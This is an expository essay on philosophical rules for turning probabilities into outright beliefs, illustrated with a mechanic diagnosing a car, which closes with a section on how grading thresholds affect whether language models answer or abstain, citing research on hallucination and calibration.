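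Their more general theorem covers every condition that depends only on logical relations and probabilities, which they call a structural condition. Suppose that a question has finitely many equally probable answers and that rational beliefs are closed under conjunction. If a structural condition is sufficient for rational belief, and even one uncertain proposition meets it, then it is rational to believe a contradiction.

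The mechanic's credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 can illustrate the proof because they equal 30, 11 and 9 fiftieths. We can divide the three faults into fifty equally likely variants, thirty of which involve the battery. Let X be an uncertain proposition that meets the condition, and let v be a variant that X rules out. For each variant w that X leaves open, swapping v and w gives a new proposition that rules out w instead of v. This proposition has the same probability and logical structure as X, so it also meets the condition. The mechanic should therefore believe X and all the new propositions, which together rule out all fifty variants.

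We can divide any question with fractional credences into equally probable variants like this. So if a closed rule is based only on logic and probability and permits uncertain beliefs, its verdicts must depend on how finely we divide the question. Lin and Kelly likewise proved, in their paper on geo-logic, that requiring acceptance rules to be independent of the question makes them trivial. Douven and Williamson leave open whether a rule could do better by using an informal notion such as similarity or knowledge.

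Their main proof needs a finite number of equally probable answers, which they say need only be specific enough to settle the relevant questions. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, replies that some questions have infinitely many answers, and that the argument should also work when every question is relevant. He extends the argument to cases where any proposition with a positive probability can be divided into less probable parts. Such a proposition can then be divided into any number of equally probable parts, which is enough to build a finite lottery around it.

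Smith's version applies only to propositions with rational-number probabilities, and to conditions that a proposition still meets when we merge some of the answers. He notes that the defeater rules Douven and Williamson discuss all use conditions of this kind. Leitgeb's stability test does too, because merging answers leaves fewer pieces of evidence that could threaten a belief. The argument would not apply to a condition that a proposition could stop meeting after a merger, but Smith finds it hard to see what would motivate one.

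*The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a reply to Douven and Williamson, argues that their general theorem lacks the force they claim for it, but accepts that it describes exactly which propositions are lottery propositions when all tickets have equal chances. By itself, the theorem allows belief in uncertain propositions when the answers to a question have unequal probabilities. The rules of Leitgeb and of Lin and Kelly permit such beliefs, but as a result their verdicts change when we divide the question differently.

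### Asking when the battery went flat

Suppose the mechanic's credences are again 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, and that the car stood unused for twenty hours before it failed to start. If the battery is flat, it is equally likely to have gone flat at any time in that period. The mechanic can ask only which part has failed, or can also ask when the battery went flat, if it did. Dividing the twenty hours into equal periods splits H1 into equally probable variants, while its total credence stays at 0.60. The table gives the mechanic's strongest belief under three rules, leaving out any detail about when the battery went flat:

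| Periods | Credence in each variant of H1 | Stability rule, r = 0.5 | Odds rule, t = 3 | Levi's rule, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | H1 | H1 or H2 | H1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | H1 or H2 | No opinion | H1 |
| 5 | 0.12 | No opinion | No opinion | H2 or H3 |
| 20 | 0.03 | No opinion | H2 or H3 | H2 or H3 |

Under the stability rule, the mechanic stops believing that the battery is flat with as few as two periods, because each variant then has a credence of 0.30, less than the 0.40 outside H1. With five periods, the least probable answers are tied at 0.12, so the rule can't exclude any of them and the mechanic has no opinion.

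The odds rule goes further and can reverse the mechanic's belief. With twenty periods, the most probable answer is that the starter motor has failed, which at 0.22 is more than seven times as probable as any variant of H1. The mechanic therefore rejects all twenty variants and believes that the battery is not flat, despite a credence of only 0.40. The stability rule can't cause this reversal because it never permits belief in anything with a credence of 1/2 or less.

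Levi's rule is based on expected utility, but it produces the same reversal with only five periods. At q = 1, its cut-off of q/n falls from 1/3 to 1/7 (about 0.14), and the credence in each variant of H1 falls to 0.12, which is below the cut-off. A more cautious mechanic with q = 0.6 never rejects the battery, but stops believing that the fuel pump is fine once there are two periods. In Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing, "the battery" can be the best guess when the only question is which part has failed. It cannot be the best guess when there are five periods, because a guess that leaves open H2, H3 and any three of the periods is just as informative and has a probability of 0.76 rather than 0.60. Both guesses leave five of the seven answers open.

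With a threshold of 0.75, Goodman and Salow's rule gives "H1 or H2" for one or two periods and no opinion for five or twenty. As with stability, the mechanic loses a belief without coming to believe its opposite. Expected-utility rules don't always depend on how the question is divided. When Easwaran and Dorst score each proposition separately, dividing H1 makes no difference, because its credence stays the same. This dependence arises when a rule chooses a whole answer and measures its informativeness by counting.

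One could repair Levi's rule by giving each of the twenty variants a twentieth of H1's informativeness. The cut-off for each variant would then be 1/60, which is below 0.03, and the cut-off for the other two parts would stay at 1/3, so the mechanic would still believe H1. Lin and Kelly could weight their answers similarly. But this works only because the mechanic treats the three parts as equally informative, and someone who started from the twenty-two answers would have no reason to do that.

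### Should the question matter?

Critics can point out that the mechanic has learned nothing about the car. Wondering when the battery went flat is not evidence that it is charged, so it seems a poor reason to stop believing that it is flat. Staffel makes the same objection with an example of an agent who loses a belief by considering an unrelated coin.

Defenders reply that people always form beliefs in response to some question. Leitgeb accepts that his theory involves "a strong form of sensitivity of belief to context". If the mechanic wants to know which part to order, the question is which part has failed, and the hour is irrelevant. Someone who wants to know both the part and the hour has a harder question, so it isn't surprising that the same credences don't settle it.

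This defends suspending judgement well, but it defends the reversals under the odds rule and Levi's rule poorly, because a mechanic who now believes that the battery is not flat has reversed an opinion without any evidence. Lin and Kelly can again reply that accepting an answer is only a modest commitment, but then the mechanic shouldn't rely on that answer when deciding whether to replace the battery.

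Defenders also need to say which question the context supplies. A natural proposal is to divide the possibilities no more finely than the decision at hand requires. The mechanic then doesn't need to distinguish the twenty hours when deciding which part to order. But suppose the battery's warranty expired halfway through the twenty hours. The mechanic now has a practical reason to distinguish the two halves, because who pays depends on the half. Under the stability rule with r = 0.5, making that distinction removes the belief that the battery is flat. The warranty doesn't weaken the mechanic's grounds for that belief, so the critics seem to be right in this case.

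The mechanic could settle the two questions separately, concluding first that the battery is flat and then leaving open when that happened. This is sensible, but it limits closure to one question at a time. Under Leitgeb's rule, or Lin and Kelly's with t = 3, an agent who asks separately of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery whether it will win can believe that it won't. If the agent combines the answers to all 100 questions, the lottery paradox returns. Defenders of question-relative belief therefore have to forbid some of the same inferences that the Lockean rule's defenders forbid, though they can still let agents combine beliefs within a single question.

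## Which rules can be described as maximising expected utility

The Lockean rule and Levi's rule come from calculations of expected utility, whereas the stability rule comes from a demand for resilient beliefs and the odds rule from a demand for tracking. Somebody might still find utilities that yield the same verdicts as the stability rule or the odds rule. We could then describe a person who follows that rule as weighing truth against informativeness in some unfamiliar way.

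A rule can be described as maximising expected utility if there is a fixed assignment of utilities under which the belief set it selects has the highest expected utility, whatever the credences are. The assignment gives each belief set a utility for each answer that might be true. These utilities can be higher for more informative beliefs, or lower for some errors than for others, but they can't depend on the credences.

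Whether a rule can be described as maximising expected utility is separate from two other questions. One is whether belief in a proposition depends only on the credence in that proposition. The other is whether any credences would make a given belief set the right one to have. A rule can do well on one of these three questions and badly on another.

### The same credence, different verdicts

Under the odds rule with t = 3, the mechanic with credences of 0.60, 0.22 and, for the fuel pump, 0.18 believes that the pump is fine. If the credences are instead 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, the leading answers are only 2.28 times as probable as the pump, and the mechanic no longer believes this. The credence that the pump is fine is 0.82 in both cases, so no threshold can produce both verdicts, even one that applies to this proposition alone.

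Levi's rule behaves in the same way and does maximise expected utility, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that the odds rule fails to. With q = 1 the cut-off in Levi's rule is 1/3, so a mechanic with credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 believes that the battery is flat. With credences of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, the starter-motor hypothesis is also above the cut-off, and the mechanic believes only "H1 or H2". Levi's rule assigns utilities to whole belief sets, so whether the mechanic believes H1 depends on the credences of its rivals as well as its own. Dietrich and List's theorem implies that any rule that keeps closure and permits belief in uncertain propositions will have cases like this.

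### Halfway between two sets of credences

If u(B, H) is the utility of having belief set B when answer H is true, the expected utility of B is

c(H1) × u(B, H1) + c(H2) × u(B, H2) + c(H3) × u(B, H3).

The expected utility of B is linear in the credences, so its value at credences halfway between two others is the average of its values at those two ends. If B has a higher expected utility than every rival at both ends, it therefore also has a higher expected utility than every rival halfway between them.

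According to *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), Osband first observed this kind of constraint in 1985. It belongs to information elicitation, the study of which payments make it worthwhile for people to report their opinions honestly. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives a simple example. To find out whether someone considers sun, rain or snow most likely tomorrow, we can offer a payment if the weather they name arrives. The mathematics is the same if we replace the payment with epistemic utility and the report with a belief set. The paper is about contracts rather than belief, so what follows is a derivation from its subject, not a result it states.

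The odds rule and the stability rule both fail the test:

| Rule | One end | Other end | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds, t = 3 | 0.60, 0.22, 0.18: H1 or H2 | 0.22, 0.60, 0.18: H1 or H2 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.18: no opinion |
| Stability, r = 0.75 | 0.74, 0.13, 0.13: no opinion | 0.13, 0.74, 0.13: no opinion | 0.435, 0.435, 0.13: H1 or H2 |

In the second row, neither end supports an uncertain belief, because 0.74 is just below 0.75 and the other two parts are equally probable. At the midpoint, the battery and the starter motor each have more than three times the pump's credence, so "H1 or H2" is stable.

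The odds rule fails for every t above 1, because we can find two such ends by making the pump slightly too improbable to keep at each. At t = 1 the rule would select only the most probable answer. This maximises expected utility if selecting the right part has utility 1 and selecting a wrong one has utility 0, but Lin and Kelly exclude it as opinionated. The stability rule fails with three answers whenever r is above 0.5, but at r = 0.5 a counterexample needs four. With credences of 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, the strongest stable proposition is that one of the first three answers is true, and the same holds if we swap the first two credences. Halfway between these assignments, at 0.35, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, the strongest stable proposition is that one of the first two answers is true.

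### Passing the halfway test is not enough

Goodman and Salow's rule with a threshold of 0.75 passes the halfway test on the mechanic's question, and so does the stability rule at r = 0.5. But the test is only a necessary condition, and neither rule is representable. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the full condition, generalising a 2009 theorem by Lambert and Shoham. The regions of credences that lead to each verdict must form the cells of a power diagram. Such a diagram gives each verdict a point and a weight, and assigns every set of credences to the verdict whose point is nearest after the weights adjust the distances. Borgwardt and Frongillo provide an efficient procedure for checking whether a division has this form.

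A little algebra shows the problem with Goodman and Salow's rule. The mechanic believes H1 exactly when its credence is at least 0.75. Just below that, the strongest belief is "H1 or H2" if the starter motor is the likelier of the other two parts, and "H1 or H3" if the pump is. If the rule maximises expected utility, then at a credence of exactly 0.75, H1 must have the same expected utility as whichever of these applies. H1's advantage in expected utility over each must therefore be a multiple of c(H1) − 0.75.

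Subtracting one advantage from the other shows that the difference in expected utility between "H1 or H2" and "H1 or H3" must also be a multiple of c(H1) − 0.75. But the rule switches between those two beliefs when H2 and H3 are equally probable, whatever the credence in H1, so the difference must be zero there. It can meet both requirements only if it is always zero. The stability rule at r = 0.5 fails for the same reason, with 0.5 in place of 0.75.

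### Can ties save the rules?

A defender might say that the belief sets in these cases are tied in expected utility, so the rule always picks one of the best options, even if others are equally good. *General Truthfulness Characterizations* calls this weaker relation "weak elicitation".

Suppose that "H1 or H2" and having no opinion are tied at 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The odds rule gives "H1 or H2" at both ends, so the expected utility of "H1 or H2" must be at least as high as that of having no opinion at each end. Its advantage averages to zero across the two ends, so it must be zero at each. But the rule would still give "H1 or H2" if we changed the credences at either end slightly, in any direction. The advantage is linear in the credences, so if it varied at all, a slight change in some direction would make it negative. It therefore can't vary, and the two belief sets must be equally good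 whichever part has failed.

By symmetry, all three two-part beliefs must be as good as having no opinion under the odds rule. The rule switches from H1 to "H1 or H2" when the battery is three times as probable as the starter motor, and from H1 to "H1 or H3" when it is three times as probable as the pump. H1 must tie with the other options along both of these lines, and since the lines aren't parallel, it must tie with them everywhere. So the odds rule maximises expected utility only if it makes no difference which of the rule's possible verdicts the mechanic believes, and in that case every rule that chooses among these verdicts maximises expected utility too.

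The stability rule fits expected-utility maximisation slightly better. Suppose that naming a single part is worth 1 if it is the right one and −3 if it isn't, and that every other belief set is worth 0. Naming a part then has positive expected utility when its credence is above 0.75, which is exactly when the stability rule with r = 0.75 names it. In all other cases, the rule's belief set is tied for the highest expected utility. These utilities also fit Goodman and Salow's rule at 0.75, but they fit a mechanic who never narrows the fault down to two parts just as well. Expected utility can therefore explain when these rules give a complete answer, but not any of their partial answers.

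### One belief set at a time

Easwaran instead treats beliefs as fundamental and credences as a mathematical summary of a whole pattern of beliefs. He therefore doesn't need to say what credences are or why they should be infinitely precise. He asks whether a Lockean believer with some assignment of credences could have a given set of beliefs.

Not every belief set can be described this way. Suppose the mechanic believes of each of the three parts that it is fine. The credences in these three propositions must add up to 2, so they can't all reach a threshold of 0.75. They can all reach a threshold of 0.6, since equal credences would be 2/3 each. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) studies the same relation using models from epistemic logic, and identifies a class of belief models that always have a matching probability function at a threshold of 1/2.

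The odds rule and the stability rule fully meet this standard on the mechanic's question. Suppose the mechanic's strongest belief is "H1 or H2". A Lockean believer with a threshold of 0.75 and credences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in H1, H2 and H3 would believe "H1 or H2", at 0.90, but not "H1 or H3" or "H2 or H3". We can find suitable credences for each of the seven consistent and closed belief sets about the three parts.

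So each verdict of the odds rule is reasonable for somebody to have, but the verdicts fit together badly as the credences change. This objection from the halfway test arises for anyone who starts from credences and wants a rule for turning them into beliefs. It may not arise for someone who thinks that beliefs come first, because Easwaran's agent has no independent credences against which to check how the verdicts fit together.

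### Letting the utilities depend on the credences

The derivations assume that utilities stay fixed when the credences change. If we drop that assumption, we can turn the odds rule into a version of Levi's rule. With n answers, Levi's cut-off is q/n, and the odds rule's is the credence in the most probable answer divided by t. The two are the same if

q = n × (credence in the most probable answer) / t.

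For three answers and t = 3, boldness equals the credence in the leading answer. The mechanic with a credence of 0.60 in the battery has a boldness of 0.60 and a cut-off of 0.20, and so rules out the pump. With credences of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, the cut-off drops to about 0.14, and the mechanic rules out nothing.

On this description, people who follow the odds rule care more about informativeness as they become more confident in the leading answer, and it is hard to see why they should. With ten answers and a leading credence of 0.50, their boldness would be about 1.67, above Levi's limit of 1. Without an independent reason for letting values vary like this, the description is trivial, because we can describe any rule as maximising a utility that rewards following it.

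Leitgeb does have an independent reason. *The Stability of Belief* distinguishes two things belief might aim at, the truth and the agent's own credences. If belief aims at the credences, it is a simplified picture of them, as in the title of Leitgeb's earlier work, *Belief as a Simplification of Probability, and What This Entails* (2014). Mierzewski describes stability on this view as an "error-minimizing method" of approximating credences.

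A simple version of the idea runs as follows. The mechanic sorts the parts into tiers of plausibility and ranks any disjunction by its most plausible member. Ranking one proposition above another is an error if the mechanic's credence in it isn't higher. Take the less certain mechanic, with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25:

- If each part has its own tier, the battery ranks above "the starter motor or the pump". This is an error, since the credences are 0.40 and 0.60.
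- If the battery and the starter motor share the top tier, the ranking contains no errors.
- If all three share one tier, there are no errors either, but the ranking draws no distinctions.

A ranking is free of errors exactly when each answer is more probable than all the answers in lower tiers combined, which is the test for stability at r = 0.5. The top tier of the most detailed error-free ranking is the strongest stable proposition, here "H1 or H2".

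This escapes the halfway test because whether a ranking contains an error depends on the credences, not on which part has failed. It also means that a mechanic who is sure the battery is flat when it is charged commits no error of this kind. Leitgeb can answer that the credences already account for the truth, and that beliefs only have to represent the credences well.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Suppose we compare only single answers, and count it as an error to rank one above another unless it is more than t times as probable. The most detailed ranking without errors is then the plausibility order that Lin and Kelly use, so the same style of argument supports their rule. But anybody who reasons with a ranking will want to compare disjunctions as well as single answers, which counts in Leitgeb's favour.

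### When there are only two answers

All of these disagreements disappear if the question is whether the battery is flat, yes or no. Each rule then believes "yes" when its credence is high enough, and each can be set to the same threshold:

| Rule | Threshold for "yes" | Setting that gives 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean | F/(T + F) | F = 3T |
| Levi | 1 − q/2 | q = 0.5 |
| Goodman and Salow | t | t = 0.75 |
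| Stability | r | r = 0.75 |
| Odds | t/(t + 1) | t = 3 |

When a question has two possible answers, the possible credences form a line, and each verdict covers one interval of it. Leaving aside credences of exactly 0.75, every rule in the table can be described as maximising expected utility, with a utility of 1 for a true belief, −3 for a false one and 0 for suspending judgement.

The rules differ only when a question has at least three possible answers, so you couldn't tell which one the mechanic was following by asking only yes-or-no questions. If you asked about each part separately, the mechanic would say under every rule that the starter motor and the pump are fine, and would have no opinion about the battery.

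### Levi's objection to the odds rule

According to Lin and Kelly, Levi rejected the odds rule "for want of a decision-theoretic justification". This was a serious complaint for Levi, since his whole research programme, as Olsson (2006) describes it in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, was built on a decision-theoretic reconstruction of epistemology. The halfway test strengthens the complaint by showing that no such justification exists if utilities depend only on what one believes and which answer is true.

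Failing to maximise expected utility does not necessarily make the odds rule irrational. On Levi's utilities, the loss can be slight. If H1, H2 and H3 have probabilities 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, and q = 0.6, having no opinion has an expected utility of 0.40, compared with 0.42 for believing "H1 or H2". Lin and Kelly can also point out that Levi's rule, though justified by expected utility, fails to solve the first of their riddles, and that they designed their own rule for tracking.

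An example can show the problem without mentioning utilities. Suppose the mechanic's credences are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, and the car's computer is about to display one of two fault codes, which the mechanic considers equally likely. One code would change the credences to 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, and the other to 0.22, 0.60 and 0.18. Under the odds rule, the mechanic doesn't now believe that the pump is fine but will believe it after reading either code, even though neither code has any bearing on the pump.

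This violates case reasoning, the principle Lin and Kelly used against threshold rules. Their rule satisfies it when the evidence only excludes answers, but a fault code excludes none of the three. They can reply that the mechanic should include the code in the question. The question then has six answers, with credences of 0.30, 0.30, 0.11, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.09. The two that involve the pump are now improbable enough to reject, so the mechanic already believes the pump is fine. That removes the conflict, but only by changing what the mechanic believes before seeing any evidence.

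The stability rule with r = 0.75 has the opposite problem. If reading the code would leave the mechanic with credences of either 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13 or 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13, the mechanic believes before reading it that the pump is fine but is certain to lose that belief afterwards, even though the credence in it stays at 0.87. Stability protects a belief only against evidence that can be stated in terms of the answers to the question. This is awkward for a theory whose main attraction is that beliefs survive new evidence.

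Some philosophers would deny that maximising expected epistemic utility is a sensible standard. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning*, argue that it may not be possible to put numbers on purely epistemic value. In ordinary decision theory, the numbers come from preferences between lotteries. If you would rather have a five-in-six chance of an orange, and otherwise nothing, than a coin toss between an orange and an apple, you must like oranges a good deal more than apples. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences yield a numerical scale if they satisfy certain axioms, such as that a person can compare any two options.

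Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think comparisons of epistemic value don't satisfy these axioms once we set aside personal preferences, as many accuracy theorists want to. They are not persuaded by the reply that credences and truth values both lie between 0 and 1, so there must be a distance between them. We could also put colours and musical notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and red would still be no closer to middle C than to blue.

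If they are right, the odds rule is not defective for failing to maximise a quantity that doesn't exist. But the same argument would also remove the accuracy-based case for the Lockean rule. It may have less force against Levi's view, since he lets inquirers set their own boldness. The fault-code example doesn't depend on numerical values for beliefs, so it still needs an answer.

Mierzewski mentions a different connection between stability and decision theory, which treats the answers as options and their credences as utilities. The stability rule then selects answers the way a very cautious chooser selects options, accepting one only if its utility exceeds the combined utility of all the rejected options, or some fixed multiple of that total. This helps us picture the rule, but it doesn't justify the rule in the way Levi wanted, because the utilities in it don't measure the value of believing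 anything.

### Acting on stable beliefs

A rule might fail to maximise the expected utility of believing and still recommend the right actions. Leitgeb proves a theorem about this in his 2014 lectures, for decisions in which only success or failure matters. An agent who decides by outright belief may perform any action they believe will succeed, whereas a Bayesian prefers the action most likely to succeed.

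Suppose the mechanic is driving out to the car and has room for two parts. A battery and a starter motor will work with probability 0.82, and a battery and a pump with probability 0.78. If the mechanic's strongest belief is "H1 or H2", the mechanic believes that the first load will work but doesn't believe that the second will, which agrees with the probabilities. If it were "H1 or H3", the mechanic would believe that the second load will work but not believe this of the first, even though the first is more likely to work.

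Leitgeb's theorem assumes that beliefs are closed and consistent. It then states that they satisfy the Humean thesis exactly when two things hold in every decision of this kind:

1. If the agent believes that one action will succeed and doesn't believe it of another, the first has the higher expected utility.
2. The agent believes that any action with the highest expected utility will succeed, and every other action they believe will succeed falls short of it by less than 1 − r times the difference between success and failure.

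He concludes that anyone who accepts closure will find it hard to avoid the Humean thesis, even on practical grounds. But the theorem covers every conceivable action, and a mechanic with no starter motors to load would never notice that "H1 or H3" was a bad choice of strongest belief.

The second condition also allows a large shortfall when r is low. At r = 0.5, the mechanic may believe that the battery is flat, and therefore that taking only a battery will work, which has a probability of 0.60. Taking all three parts would be certain to work if the van had room for them, but the shortfall of 0.40 is within the permitted 0.5. At r = 0.9, the shortfall must be below 0.1, and with these credences the mechanic then believes only that one of the three parts has failed.

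Whether a rule passes this test has little to do with whether it can be represented as maximising expected utility. With three answers and t = 3, every verdict of the odds rule is also stable at r = 0.5, so a mechanic who follows it gets the same practical guarantee. The guarantee disappears on finely divided questions, as with Goodman and Salow's computer, where someone following the rule would call a technician instead of pressing the start button. Levi's rule can be represented this way, but it can also do badly on the test. When the mechanic distinguishes five periods in which the battery might have gone flat, Levi's rule with q = 1 recommends believing "H2 or H3". The mechanic then expects a starter motor and a pump to fix the car (probability 0.40) but doesn't expect a battery to fix it, even though that is more likely (probability 0.60).

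Most decisions involve more than success and failure. Suppose that fitting a new battery without further tests saves 20 dollars if the old one is flat and wastes 100 if it isn't, while testing first neither saves nor wastes money. At a credence of 0.60 that the battery is flat, skipping the tests has an expected cost of 28 dollars. A mechanic who acted on the stable belief that the battery is flat would skip them anyway. Raising r makes such mistakes rarer, but for any r below 1, high enough stakes can still cause them.

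They can't occur if the stakes are limited. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) observes that if nobody will face stakes of more than about 10 to 1, probabilities above 0.9 make no practical difference from certainty. The exact threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, above which it is worthwhile to risk ten dollars to gain one. Someone who expects odds no worse than 10 to 1 could set r at 0.91 and bet on their strongest belief without checking their credences.

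Stability can keep a plan worth following as evidence comes in, which high probability alone does not ensure. Suppose the credences are 0.85, 0.07 and 0.08. "The battery or the starter motor" has a probability of 0.92, so it is worth risking ten dollars to gain one on it. If the mechanic then finds the battery charged, the probability falls to 0.47, and a plan that relied on the belief becomes a bad one halfway through the repair. With credences of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, the same proposition is stable at r = 0.91. Finding the battery charged would lower its probability only from 0.96 to 0.92, so the mechanic could carry on with the plan.

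## When language models commit to an answer and when they abstain

A mechanic who fits a new battery without further tests gains if the diagnosis is right and loses if it is wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can face a similar choice when they are tested. A model can answer a question or say "I don't know", and the grading determines how confident it should be before it answers.

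### Grading sets a threshold

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a grading rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer earns −τ, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above τ. This is the Lockean threshold F/(T + F) again, with T = 1 − τ and F = τ. Other graders use different numbers for the same incentive. With τ at 0.75, three versions are:

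| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terven and colleagues' rule | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Dividing the first row by 0.25 gives the second, and adding 0.75 to the first gives the third, so the same replies are best under all three.

The best answer to give is always the most probable one. A mechanic with a credence of 0.60 that the battery is at fault should name it when τ is 0.5, for an expected score of 0.10, and abstain when τ is 0.75. These tests don't allow a partial answer such as "the battery or the starter motor", even if the mechanic's credence in it is 0.82.

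### Why tests without penalties reward guessing

Most tests of language models in effect set τ at 0, because a correct answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently, a failure known as hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers lose no points, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Abstaining always scores 0. If one of finitely many plausible answers is correct, at least one of them has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0. Under this scoring, someone with no idea when a stranger was born should still name a date, because it has one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3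 for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

The errors begin when a model first learns to predict text, before any test. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, may appear in that text only once and follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but that would lower its accuracy score. Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

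Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it makes more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. If each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

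The comparison shows that ranking models by accuracy can favour one that guesses, but not that it causes models to guess. In an earlier and more direct test of the effect of rewarding accuracy, Terven and colleagues trained some copies of three models with a reward for correct answers only, and others with an added penalty for errors. They then graded all the copies with thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 on two sets of questions. The copies trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This supports the argument, though selecting models by accuracy puts less pressure on them than training them for it.

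As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in each question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because each error loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2).

### Bad credences or a misapplied threshold?

Credences are calibrated if they match the frequency of correct answers, so that 80% of the answers with a credence of 0.8 are right. A model with calibrated credences that follows the grading rule has an expected score of at least 0. It answers only when its credence is above τ, so the share of its answers that are right should also be above τ.

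In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then among the strongest models. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, which would mean that the models applied the threshold to credences that were too high. Models with sensible credences could also get these scores if they didn't apply the threshold properly.

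Even calibrated credences can be of little use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that has a credence of 0.6 in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but under the grading rule it should answer everything at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.75. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher credences than wrong ones.

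A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the published results that Yona and colleagues review, models mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A model that abstains often may therefore be following the rule correctly, but with credences that discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers.

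### Stating the threshold, and then the probability

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tries to separate these failures. The main experiment covers 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, taken from three stages in the later training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon put the grading rule after each question in a form such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and added that abstaining would count as 75% correct. In some prompts, a further line told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". On 500 trivia questions, the average abstention rates were:

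| Stated threshold | Without the "I abstain" line | With the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, but raising the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5.

Badly calibrated credences can't fully explain this. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 must have a credence of at most 0.5 in its answer, so it should also decline at 0.9. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%. No fixed credences could produce those decisions, although the stated threshold might have changed a model's credences.

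With the extra line, the decisions were much more orderly and would fit a model whose credence was below 0.5 for almost every question. A high abstention rate can therefore look like caution when the model is mostly reacting to the wording.

Moon next removed the need for the models to estimate their own chances. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the grading rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. Moon measured how much this change in threshold affected the models' choices when it should have, minus how much it affected them when it shouldn't have. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

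This is good evidence that small models fail to apply the threshold, but a model that gradually becomes more likely to answer as the probability rises would also score well below 1, even with its thresholds in the right places. Some models also gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability, which could lower their scores too. However, the final version of OLMo 3, from a family that relied almost entirely on the stated probability, still scored only 0.09.

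Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on fewer questions. But when they decided about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points. They could partly apply a threshold to a probability they were given, but hardly did so when they weren't given a probability.

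The models' credences were poor as well. When told never to abstain, the 12 checkpoints were right on 35% to 61% of questions. Yet the final version of Tulu 3 stated a confidence of at least 90% in 99% of its answers. A better estimate comes from asking the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer is true, and reading off the probability it assigns to replying "True". Moon recalibrated these probabilities against questions with known answers and had a program apply the threshold. With τ at 0.5, the average scores per question were:

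| Who or what decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model, with the "I abstain" line | 0.025 |
| A program, using recalibrated probabilities | 0.092 |
| Someone who knows which answers are right | 0.237 |

The program did better mainly because it answered 46% of questions instead of 7%. Its advantage comes partly from applying the threshold and partly from correcting the credences. The larger remaining gap exists because the credences don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

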